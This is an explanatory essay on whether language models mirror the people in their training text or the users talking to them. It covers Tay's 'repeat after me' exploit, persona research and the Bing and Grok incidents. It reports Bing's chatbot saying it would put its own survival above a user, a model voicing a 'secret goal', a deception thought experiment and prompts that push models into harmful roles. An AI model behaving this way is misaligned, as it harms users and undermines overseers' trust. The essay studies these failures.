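# Whether language models mirror human behaviour, and whether that means they must be tested in public

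## The claim and where it comes from

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and misogynist messages. The episode gave an early form to a claim that people now make about language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They claim that a model reflects the people whose writing it was trained on and the people who talk to it, and that its makers can therefore learn its faults only by letting many people use it. The first part of the claim is about what causes a model's behaviour and the second is about how best to find its failures, so evidence for one part doesn't necessarily support the other.

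### Tay and Peter Lee's lesson

Microsoft described Tay as an experiment in "conversational understanding" and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) quoted the launch pitch, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, explained the project's background two days after the launch in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft had released in China in 2014, had some 40 million users, and that its success made the company wonder whether a similar program would captivate people in a very different culture. Before the launch, the team built filters, ran user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions, aiming, he said, to make talking to it "a positive experience". Twitter then seemed the logical place to reach a much larger group of users. Bass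 (2016), in *Clippy's Back*, quoted Lili Cheng, who ran the lab behind Tay, as predicting that "Tay is going to offend somebody."

The early exchanges were harmless banter. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. According to CNNMoney (2016), users caused this in two ways. Some typed "repeat after me", which made Tay post whatever they typed next, and others tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Tay had sent more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft took it offline, about 16 hours after launch. Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He called his team's failure to prepare for that attack a critical oversight and took full responsibility for it.

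In Microsoft's post, Lee also argued that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which makes the challenges as much social as technical. He said the company would do what it could to limit technical exploits but could not fully predict every misuse without learning from mistakes. He concluded that to do AI right, one has to iterate "with many people and often in public forums". Developers should enter each forum with great caution, he added, improve step by step, and avoid offending people in the process. The last condition is hard to reconcile with the others, because a mistake in a public forum has usually offended somebody before anyone can learn from it.

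### How Tay produced its replies

Microsoft disclosed little about how Tay worked. According to the launch page, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*, the main source was anonymised public data that the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered", and a staff that included improvisational comedians contributed further material. Tay also had prepared replies for some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

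Tay may have picked up its abuse from the people abusing it, but this is much less certain than the usual retelling suggests. Microsoft encouraged that reading in its press statement, which appears in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) and attributes the inappropriate responses to a system that was still learning. Later, IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) described Tay as internalising the trolls' language and repeating it unprompted. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, make the stronger claim that the model trained itself on every new conversation. They cite Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016) for this, but Lee's post contains no such claim.

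Much of the case that Tay learned from users rests on a few tweets that no user had dictated. In the best known, Tay answered a question about whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist by saying that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." IEEE Spectrum treats this as language absorbed from trolls. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) treats it as an ordinary misfire by a program that strings together associated words from a large body of text. The blog at first said that phrases people fed in through "repeat after me" became part of Tay's vocabulary, but withdrew the statement the same day after a search for later reuse found none. It suggests that the command was a hand-written rule, left over from development, that somebody should have removed, but acknowledges that this is inference made without access to the code. A commenter on the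 post who claimed to have worked on Tay called it a search engine and "NOT AI", but nothing on the page backs up the claim.

Tay does not seem to have adopted a view. Within 15 hours, as The Verge noted, it called feminism a "cancer" and also posted "i love feminism now". Many of its worst tweets were plain copies. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rest came from the original data or from that day's conversations, as Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said at the time.

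Tay was not a language model in the present sense. It predated the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current models, which dates from 2017. Its closest relative with a published description is XiaoIce, which is explained in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018). A search fetches up to 400 candidate replies from a database of earlier exchanges, an older, recurrent type of neural network writes others, and a ranking program picks one. By 2018 the developers had collected more than 30 billion pairs of messages and replies from XiaoIce's own chats, and 70 per cent of its responses came from those past conversations. Tay may have worked in a similar way, but the paper does not cover Tay.

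### The contrast with XiaoIce

Lee compared Tay's failure with XiaoIce's "great experience" in China. If chatbots mirror their users, we would expect roughly this contrast between two different publics, and some commentators interpreted it that way. An essay from Santa Clara University quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suspected that censorship and users' fear of losing their accounts had protected the Chinese bot.

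The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the bots differed in more than their users. XiaoIce's developers kept only stored replies that were empathetic and fitted its character, and removed inappropriate content. Lui (2016), in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*, reported that Microsoft had confirmed that XiaoIce avoided some subjects, but had not said whether these included political ones. Darrow (2017), in *Uh Oh*, reported that the Chinese internet company Tencent had removed the bot, there called XiaoBing, from its chat app after it told users that its "China dream is to go to America". The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese chatbots go rogue on political matters* reported that a version on another Tencent app answered questions about Chinese politics by saying it was "too young to understand". The remark about America was a fault only by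 a censor's standards, but three years of conversation with millions of people had not prevented it from reaching the public.

XiaoIce illustrates Lee's method better than it illustrates his contrast. Shum, He and Li (2018), all at Microsoft, argued in *From Eliza to XiaoIce* that a social chatbot must keep learning from its users. The XiaoIce team relied heavily on live A/B tests, in which some users get a new component and the rest do not. In one month-long test, a module for changing the subject was credited with an extra half a turn per conversation. Another test accompanied a rise in active users from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. Both figures measure engagement, so a developer who uses figures like these to iterate in public learns what keeps people talking, but learns about harm only if someone measures that too.

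### The argument

Put in steps, the reasoning in Lee's post runs as follows.

1. The system's behaviour comes from people.
2. Nobody can fully predict what people will do with it.
3. So the system must meet many people before anyone can know its faults.

The first premise is about causes and the second is about discovery, and a person could accept either without the other. For example, a lock does not copy burglars, but its maker may learn a lot from those who try to open it. The conclusion also doesn't specify who the many people are. They could be paid testers or customers under contract, and Lee himself wrote "often" in public, not always.

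Tay supports the argument less clearly than its fame suggests. A crowd did quickly find what Microsoft's own studies had missed. According to the reconstruction in Exploring Possibility Space, a thread about Tay opened on the message board 4chan at 11:00, and its readers goaded the bot for hours without much effect. At about 16:50 one user stumbled on "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions were on the board. But if the command was a built-in rule, an engineer with a list of Tay's features could have found it sooner, and without an audience. Users wrote the words in those tweets, but Tay posted them because of how the feature was written. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) treats Lee's talk of iteration as partly an excuse and partly right. The game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, thought the harm was foreseeable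 given Twitter's history of abuse. New America's essay accepts that Tay was "a mirror of sorts" but calls the image "profoundly mediated", because designers choose the data, the filters and the place of release.

Lee was writing about systems that learn from interaction. The claim about training text became prominent with later models, which developers trained on enormous collections of writing before anyone used them. The Verge had raised both worries the day after Tay's launch, asking how anyone could teach AI from public data without including humanity's worst traits, and what would happen to bots "that mirror their users". The two worries need separate treatment because of how developers build an assistant.

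### How a present-day assistant is made

Developers first pre-train a neural network on a very large, mostly human-written collection of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The network therefore achieves a low average penalty by continuing each passage much as its author did, whether the passage is a tirade or a recipe. The trained network is called a base model.

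Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, on ratings from people or other models, and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that passes a test. Much of this is reinforcement learning, which makes a behaviour more likely when it earns a high score, whether or not any human text shows that behaviour.

At each turn, a finished assistant's input is the conversation so far, usually preceded by instructions from the company that runs it. Most deployed models do not change their weights during a chat. An abusive user can change what the model does later in the same conversation, because the abuse is now part of the input, but the next user gets the same weights. When an assistant seems to remember someone, software has usually saved notes and put them back into the input. Conversations affect the weights only if the company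 keeps them and trains on them later. Most current assistants therefore cannot undergo what the popular story about Tay describes, in which a few thousand trolls retrain a bot for everyone in an afternoon.

"Mirroring" can mean three things. First, a mirror of the text behaves like the people and characters in its training text, whoever is using it. Second, a mirror of the user takes on the tone, beliefs and wishes of the current user. People gave this as one explanation for the hostile replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Third, a system may learn from its users over time, so that one person's messages change the replies another person gets later. XiaoIce's database was designed to do this, and a company does it more slowly when it includes chat logs in the next round of training.

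Developers can look for copies of the training text before release, by examining that text and probing the base model. A model copies its current user only in conversation, though hired testers can hold that conversation. What a model learns over time depends on what a real population of users types. Lee had this last situation in mind, and his conclusion is most natural there.

The rival view is that models also fail in ways they didn't learn from human text, because of how developers build, train and score them. If so, some failures have no human counterpart that people would recognise, and watching people chat with a model may be a poor way to find them.

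### Forms of public testing

Developers can let the public find a model's faults in several ways. In an open release, such as Tay's, anybody may use the system, and the developer learns from logs, complaints and the press. Some developers also publish the weights, after which they cannot withdraw the model. A limited preview admits people from a waiting list or a chosen group of customers, so that fewer people encounter a fault before the company can act on it. Under OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, each release is meant to make the next one safer. Live A/B tests, such as XiaoIce's, run inside a product that is already public. In organised public red-teaming, volunteers follow agreed rules and have a fixed time to try to make a model fail, while the organisers record what they do. Because these volunteers look for faults on purpose, they resemble the 4chan users who targeted Tay more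 than the young Americans Microsoft had hoped would chat with it.

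## The view that a model reflects the people who wrote its training text

The claim that a model's behaviour comes from people is strongest for pre-training, since a network can predict human writing well only by reproducing the habits of the people who wrote it. Proponents add that post-training changes less than it appears to, because it selects one character from the many the network has already learned to write. Most of the dispute is about this second claim, which is empirical, whereas the claim about prediction is mathematical.

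### Why accurate prediction means imitation

Suppose that a certain insult appears 100 times in the training text, and that the person insulted retorts in 60 cases, apologises in 30 and leaves in 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each reaction as one token. A predictor that gives these reactions probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an average loss of

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

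where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A predictor with a kinder view of people might give them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Its loss is higher:

−(0.6 ln 0.2 + 0.3 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.30 nats.

No set of probabilities can do better than 0.90. If pᵢ is the share of each reaction in the text and qᵢ is the probability that the predictor gives it, the average loss, or cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

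−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The first part depends only on the text, so no predictor can reduce it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. It accounts for the kinder predictor's extra loss of 0.40 nats. A predictor that gave retorts a higher probability than their frequency in the text would also have a higher loss, so the loss is lowest when the predictor matches the text, rather than when it is kinder or crueller.

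A model need not behave like an average person, because training rewards a network for picking up clues about who is writing and continuing the text as that sort of person would. Suppose half of the 100 insults come from a gaming forum, where 45 people retort, 3 apologise and 2 leave, and half from office e-mails, where 15 retort, 27 apologise and 8 leave. The totals are the same as before, but a predictor that uses the surrounding text to identify the source, and adjusts its probabilities to match, lowers the average loss from 0.90 to about 0.69 nats.

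The argument has limits even within pre-training. Real networks approach the minimum loss without reaching it, and the minimum determines how a network continues a passage only if the training text contains similar ones. The text also comes only from people who write things down, and it includes fictional villains and robots, so it is not a representative sample of how people behave.

### The persona selection model

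The fullest recent statement of the view is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It compares a base model to an author who must keep track of every character's psychology. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. The paper calls the characters a model learns to write in this way "personas". They include real people, fictional people, and both real and fictional AI systems.

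They don't claim that the idea is original. The earlier statements they cite include those by Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus, both from 2022, and by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, from 2023. Their contribution was to name the model, gather the evidence and ask how much the model leaves unexplained.

A base model can serve as a crude assistant if a developer gives it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it continue the Assistant's part. Amanda Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations, in which the Assistant was always helpful, before the user's request. The model was still only predicting text, but the samples made helpful replies the most likely continuation.

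According to the persona selection model, post-training leaves this arrangement in place and refines the character. Each training example is a prompt with a reply for the network to imitate or avoid, and it serves as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Characters who would have given an approved reply become more probable, and characters who would not have given it become less so. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

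P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | prompt, character).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before post-training the network treats the Assistant as helpful with probability 0.5, curt with probability 0.3 and manipulative with probability 0.2. The developers then train it on a patient answer to a confused customer, which the three characters would give with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying and rescaling gives new probabilities of about 0.77, 0.08 and 0.15. The curt character has lost about three-quarters of its probability, but the manipulative one has lost only about a quarter, because manipulative people are often patient too. If the manipulative character were as likely as the helpful one to give the patient answer, the example would not have changed their relative probabilities. On this account, developers can approve every reply in the training set and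 still leave some probability on a character they would not want.

Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this picture, that further training is only such updating, is somewhat too strong for the evidence. They make the looser claim that the best way to predict what an assistant will do is to ask what the Assistant character would do. They use this claim to explain emergent misalignment, since a narrow set of bad examples is evidence of a bad character. They also accept that a model can leave the character entirely. Milad Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that an assistant asked to repeat a word such as "company" many times could eventually start producing text resembling its pre-training data, which a helpful person would not do.

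### Behaviour that seems to come from human writing

If post-training selects a character from human writing, assistants should show human traits that nobody trained them to have. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did.

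Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional language, and panic does not help Gemini win. They conclude that the models are predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would say. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, goes further. It describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds that the company would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like, even if it tried.

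Some of the borrowed material comes from fiction about machines. The researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wrecks the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training would have produced this goal. The continuation is good evidence that the model drew its answer from such writing, but it is not evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the researchers' opening presupposed one.

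These cases are suggestive, but the researchers chose them and explained them afterwards. Nobody has counted how often assistants do and don't act like characters in their training text, and Marks and colleagues admit that it is often hard to judge whether a behaviour supports their account. When an assistant makes a mistake that no person would make, they attribute it to the network being too limited to simulate the character properly.

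Another version of the view is that models reflect the shape of stories as well as the people in them. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, suggest that models absorb conventions such as the underdog, the antagonist and the arc from tension to resolution, and drift towards them as a conversation lengthens. Their paper reviews existing studies and reports no new experiments. One of those studies, by Yi and colleagues, found that models play characters less faithfully the more villainous the characters are. Rigby and colleagues attribute this to how common kind characters are in human writing, whereas Yi and colleagues mainly blame safety training. Rigby and colleagues concede that training on human ratings changes a model so much that it is hard to attribute any particular drift to storytelling in the original text.

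### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for characters inside a network. For each token the network processes, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. This list can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a method for finding directions in this space, which they called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy.

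Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models. They began with paired descriptions of a character, for example one who intends to cause harm and one who is harmless, and had the model continue each. A second model scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discarded those that scored too low. They averaged the activations at one layer over the remaining texts and subtracted one average from the other, so that

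v = (mean activation for the evil texts) − (mean activation for the harmless texts).

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they added a scaled copy of v to the activations (known as steering) while the model wrote about something neutral, and measured how much the trait score rose.

They mainly studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers had published copies saved at many points during pre-training. They tested 17 of these copies for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Working persona vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pre-training, although humour had barely emerged by the end of it. Vectors from very early copies still steered the finished assistant, which is hard to explain if post-training builds the Assistant's traits from nothing. The experiment is the best direct test so far of the claim that the base model already contains the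 raw material for those traits.

The early vectors were rough versions of the later ones. Their cosine similarity to the final direction started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The effects were also modest. In a comparison of ways to extract the evil vector, unsteered text scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and steering with the standard vector added 12.8 points.

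Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". They found that most of the turning down happens when developers train the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results made little further difference. Their conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment, because steering shows that pushing a model in a certain direction produces a trait, but not whether the model uses that direction when it shows the trait unprompted. Most of the results held when they repeated the work on a second open model, Apertus-8B, but evil vectors from before a late point in pre-training had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

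*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotion from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of instruction-tuned ones, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The support is weaker than that, because any model that predicts human writing well needs to register the emotions in it, whatever post-training later adds. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put desired values into the pre-training data, but most of the difference in measured behaviour emerged only after post-training, which suggests that post-training plays a larger role.

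### The Assistant Axis

Persona vectors capture single traits, but in *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters and asked where the Assistant stands among them. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from reviewer and consultant to ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers, and kept those that another model judged to be in character. They averaged the activations over these answers to get a point for each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points varied most.

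In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters at one end to evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. Roles had nearly the same positions along it in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, but in the middle of the range on the other main directions. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's average activation when it answers as itself and its average activation across all roles.

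Lu and colleagues then asked whether the axis existed before post-training. They took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the corresponding base models, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to". With the axis added, the base models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as people with a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in the training text and gains further associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

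The model can leave that character without anyone intending it. Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three assistants stayed close to their default when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Distance from the default correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often a model then answered harmful questions. The character also made a difference, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, though both lie about equally far from the Assistant.

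Lu and colleagues could reduce the harm by limiting how far the activations moved. If h is a layer's activation, v the axis and τ a chosen minimum, their rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

which changes nothing while the activation's component along the axis is above τ and raises it to τ when it falls below. Prompts that told a model to play a harmful character had succeeded in 65 to 89 per cent of cases across the three models. In the two models on which the researchers report the limit's effects, Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on four tests of ability. This is the strongest evidence that the position of the Assistant among other characters affects what a model does, since changing the position changed the behaviour. But the characters account for only part of what goes on inside. In ordinary chats, the directions that distinguish them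 explained between 19 and 34 per cent of the variation in activations. The researchers think that the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

### What the methods may miss

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which human writing describes at length. If they are right, a developer can look for such behaviour before release, without the public forums that Lee recommended after Tay. Anthropic already checks its models' activations for a list of such traits as part of its audits.

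That hope depends on whether the methods can detect anything else. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers search where it is easiest to look. Features that a network keeps from pre-training may be systematically easier to interpret than features it learns afterwards, in which case researchers will mostly find the former and become too confident in the account. Extracting a persona vector also starts with a description of a trait in English, and the Assistant Axis started with a list of roles that Claude helped to write, so neither procedure can easily find a tendency that nobody has named.

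Researchers have found some features that exist only after post-training, related to matters such as refusing requests, responding to false information and answering questions about the model's own emotions. In a study by Julian Minder and colleagues, features that exist only after post-training made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Marks and colleagues say they have no good way to judge how much that matters, and a small number of features could still control important behaviour.

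### What might lie behind the persona

Even if the Assistant is a character, people disagree about whether the network that produces it has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation. The Assistant may pursue goals inside the simulation, but the network has none. If so, understanding the Assistant would be enough to predict the model's behaviour.

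At the other end, people who write about AI risk often picture a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. In this picture, the network is an agent with alien goals that plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. In an extreme situation it could stop playing the Assistant, and nobody could have foreseen this from the character.

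An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching between personas. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might write as Alice except when the Olympics come up, and then switch to Bob. In that case the system deceives its users even though neither persona lies, and a developer who searched only for a dishonest persona could miss the deception.

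Another human-like character may also be playing the Assistant, as an actor plays a role, or the Assistant may be a well-meaning character in a story that leads it to a bad end. Both the actor and the story would still come from human writing, so these possibilities depart less from the mirror view than the shoggoth does.

The researchers' observations fit several of these views. Without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request "Please write me a poem about cats" with computer code in which such a sentence might appear. A base model behaves this way, which is evidence against the view that the network is an agent pursuing its goals everywhere. A second experiment is evidence against pure simulation. The researchers wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, with a coin toss to decide between them, and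 had the model continue the message from the point where the coin landed. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent of the time. Its base model generally gave the two sides about equal chances across 50 variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. This can be explained on the shoggoth view as a sign that the network itself has preferences, or on the operating-system view as the character's traits affecting everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the question.

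Proponents of this view give two reasons for expecting the persona to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and it is easier for training to adapt existing characters than to build a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted one forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. Neither reason is secure, because reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from networks that started with random weights and saw no human games. A network can therefore learn to pursue goals without copying a human character, and the more post-training an assistant receives, the more room there is for something similar to happen. Developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, and the view's proponents had not found it a worse guide to behaviour during that year, but they present this as an intuition and not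 a measurement.

### Criticism of the model

Some critics accept that models play characters but deny that the Assistant is just one of them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, treat it as a privileged persona, unlike the roles a model can take on for a few lines. They also doubt that every character a model can play counts as a persona in their sense, because some have no stable profile that anyone could recognise again.

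*role playing vs self modelling*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a sharper version of this objection. It compares the Assistant with a simulated John F. Kennedy. A model playing Kennedy would soon see evidence that something was wrong, since users would ask it to fix computer programs and it would know dozens of languages. A model playing the Assistant encounters users, software tools and saved notes, which are what an AI assistant should expect. The essay argues that reinforcement learning exposes a model to the results of its own actions and so pushes its picture of itself towards the truth, at least where there is evidence to learn from. Developers may be free to choose the Assistant's manners, but they would struggle to produce a skilled programming model that believed it was a president in the 1960s.

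The writer also finds the evidence from inside models unconvincing. A man who came to believe he was Jesus would presumably keep using the same brain to represent the world, so finding that two characters use the same machinery does not show that they have equal standing. Nobody seems to have trained the Kennedy programmer, so the argument remains a thought experiment. If it is right, some of an assistant's traits come from what happens to it in training and use, rather than from any person in the text.

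Others worry about relying on the account as models become more powerful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that developers can select for human concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" without much difficulty, and counts this as a success for persona theory. But it calls the theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave in future, and argues that Anthropic is probably taking a risk by basing its main safety plan on the theory. Anthropic's own summary says the company is less confident about whether the account is complete and whether it will last.

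## The view that a model reflects the person talking to it

An assistant's replies depend on the conversation so far as well as on its character. In the training text, a question full of technical terms usually drew a technical answer, and an insult often drew another insult. A user's tone and assumptions therefore change which replies are likely.

If x is the conversation and c is the kind of exchange it might belong to, then

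P(reply | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(reply | x, c),

where the sum runs over every kind of exchange. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are only two kinds, a help desk and a quarrel, and that a hostile reply has a probability of 0.001 in the first and 0.5 in the second. After a polite question, the network gives the quarrel a probability of 0.02, so the chance of a hostile reply is about 1 per cent. If a few insults from the user raise the quarrel to 0.4, the chance of a hostile reply rises to 20 per cent.

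The model's own replies also become part of the input. If the polite user gets the hostile reply, the probability of a quarrel rises from 0.02 to about 0.91 by Bayes' rule. The chance that the next reply is hostile is then about 46 per cent, though the user has typed nothing rude. The longer a conversation lasts, the more of it the model has written, so a bad reply late in a chat may reflect the model's earlier output more than the user.

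### Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis

In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) asked why three people who had interviewed language models came away with such different opinions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, found that Google's LaMDA could understand social situations. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter concluded that OpenAI's GPT-3 was clueless. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that LaMDA was sentient.

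Sejnowski suggested that the replies Hofstadter and Lemoine received roughly reflected what each man had said. Hofstadter asked nonsensical questions and received nonsensical answers. Lemoine opened by telling LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. In Alan Turing's test, a person judges a machine by its conversation. Sejnowski called his version a reverse Turing test because the machine's replies would reveal the person's intelligence and beliefs.

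He also put some of Hofstadter's questions to GPT-3. When the prompt described the model only as a highly intelligent question-answering bot, it gave the record for walking across the English Channel as 10 hours and 33 minutes. When he added an instruction to answer "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did. He then widened the instruction to cover questions with no clear answer, and GPT-3 dismissed "How tall is an ant?" on the grounds that ants vary in size.

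These trials show that a sentence of instruction can greatly change a model's answers, but not that the answers track the intelligence of the person asking, since the same man typed both prompts. Hofstadter's poor result also counts against that claim, because he is a Pulitzer Prize winner, and Sejnowski had to attribute the result to Hofstadter's "naïve priming". In another trial, Sejnowski told GPT-3 "I am a neuroscientist" and asked it to summarise a technical abstract for a seven-year-old. He thought the summary was much better than any he could have written, which shouldn't happen if the model only reflects its user.

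Sejnowski proposed a proper test, in which human raters would score the intelligence of both interviewer and model. He expected the two scores to be highly correlated, but he did not run the test. His evidence was three interviews conducted by other people with two models, plus a handful of prompts. The Salk Institute's *AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (2023), issued when the paper appeared in *Neural Computation*, makes the claim more boldly, quoting Sejnowski as saying, "The persona of the interviewer is mirrored back."

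### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023, the month the paper came out, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on a model from OpenAI. Some early users had alarming conversations with it. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him that his marriage was unhappy. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential instructions, that it would probably choose its own survival over his. Another user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and, when corrected, complained that the person had "not been a good user".

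Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on what the company had learned in the first week, traced such replies to sessions of 15 or more questions. The company explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The model also tried at times to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked", which could lead to a style Microsoft hadn't intended. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never encounter it.

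The second reason, that the model reflects the person talking to it, explains only some of what happened. Roose had asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality, so he invited a confession of some kind. But when he tried to change the subject, it went back to declaring its love. The person looking for a film had asked an ordinary question and was scolded. A model that continues its own earlier output would be more likely to produce both results than one that copies the user's tone. Microsoft published no tests that would distinguish between these two explanations.

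Within days, Microsoft announced a limit in a second post under the title *The new Bing & Edge*. Users could have 5 turns per session and 50 per day, after which the software cleared the conversation. A turn was one question and one reply. Microsoft said it set the limit because long chats cause confusion, and did not mention tone. A short session contains less text from both the user and the model, so the limit would help under either explanation.

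Microsoft drew the same lesson that Peter Lee had drawn from Tay. It wrote that it had to build the product in the open with its users, and that "this can't be done solely in the lab." Its better example is the people who used the chatbot for social entertainment, which Microsoft said it had not fully envisioned. A laboratory can't easily plan tests for a use that nobody there has thought of. The fault with long sessions is weaker support, because private testing could have revealed it. According to Microsoft, about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages. If so, a random sample of 300 chats would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one that long. A few hundred sessions with ordinary people under contract could have shown the company that some users talk for that long, and its testers could then have done the same.

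### Grok's instructions

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* reports that Grok also suggested people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software that feeds text to the model. According to the statement in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the update was active for 16 hours and the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

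The update had added instructions to the model's input. xAI tested removing parts of them and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging. The third read, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." xAI said this third line had made Grok give priority to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, instead of responding responsibly or refusing.

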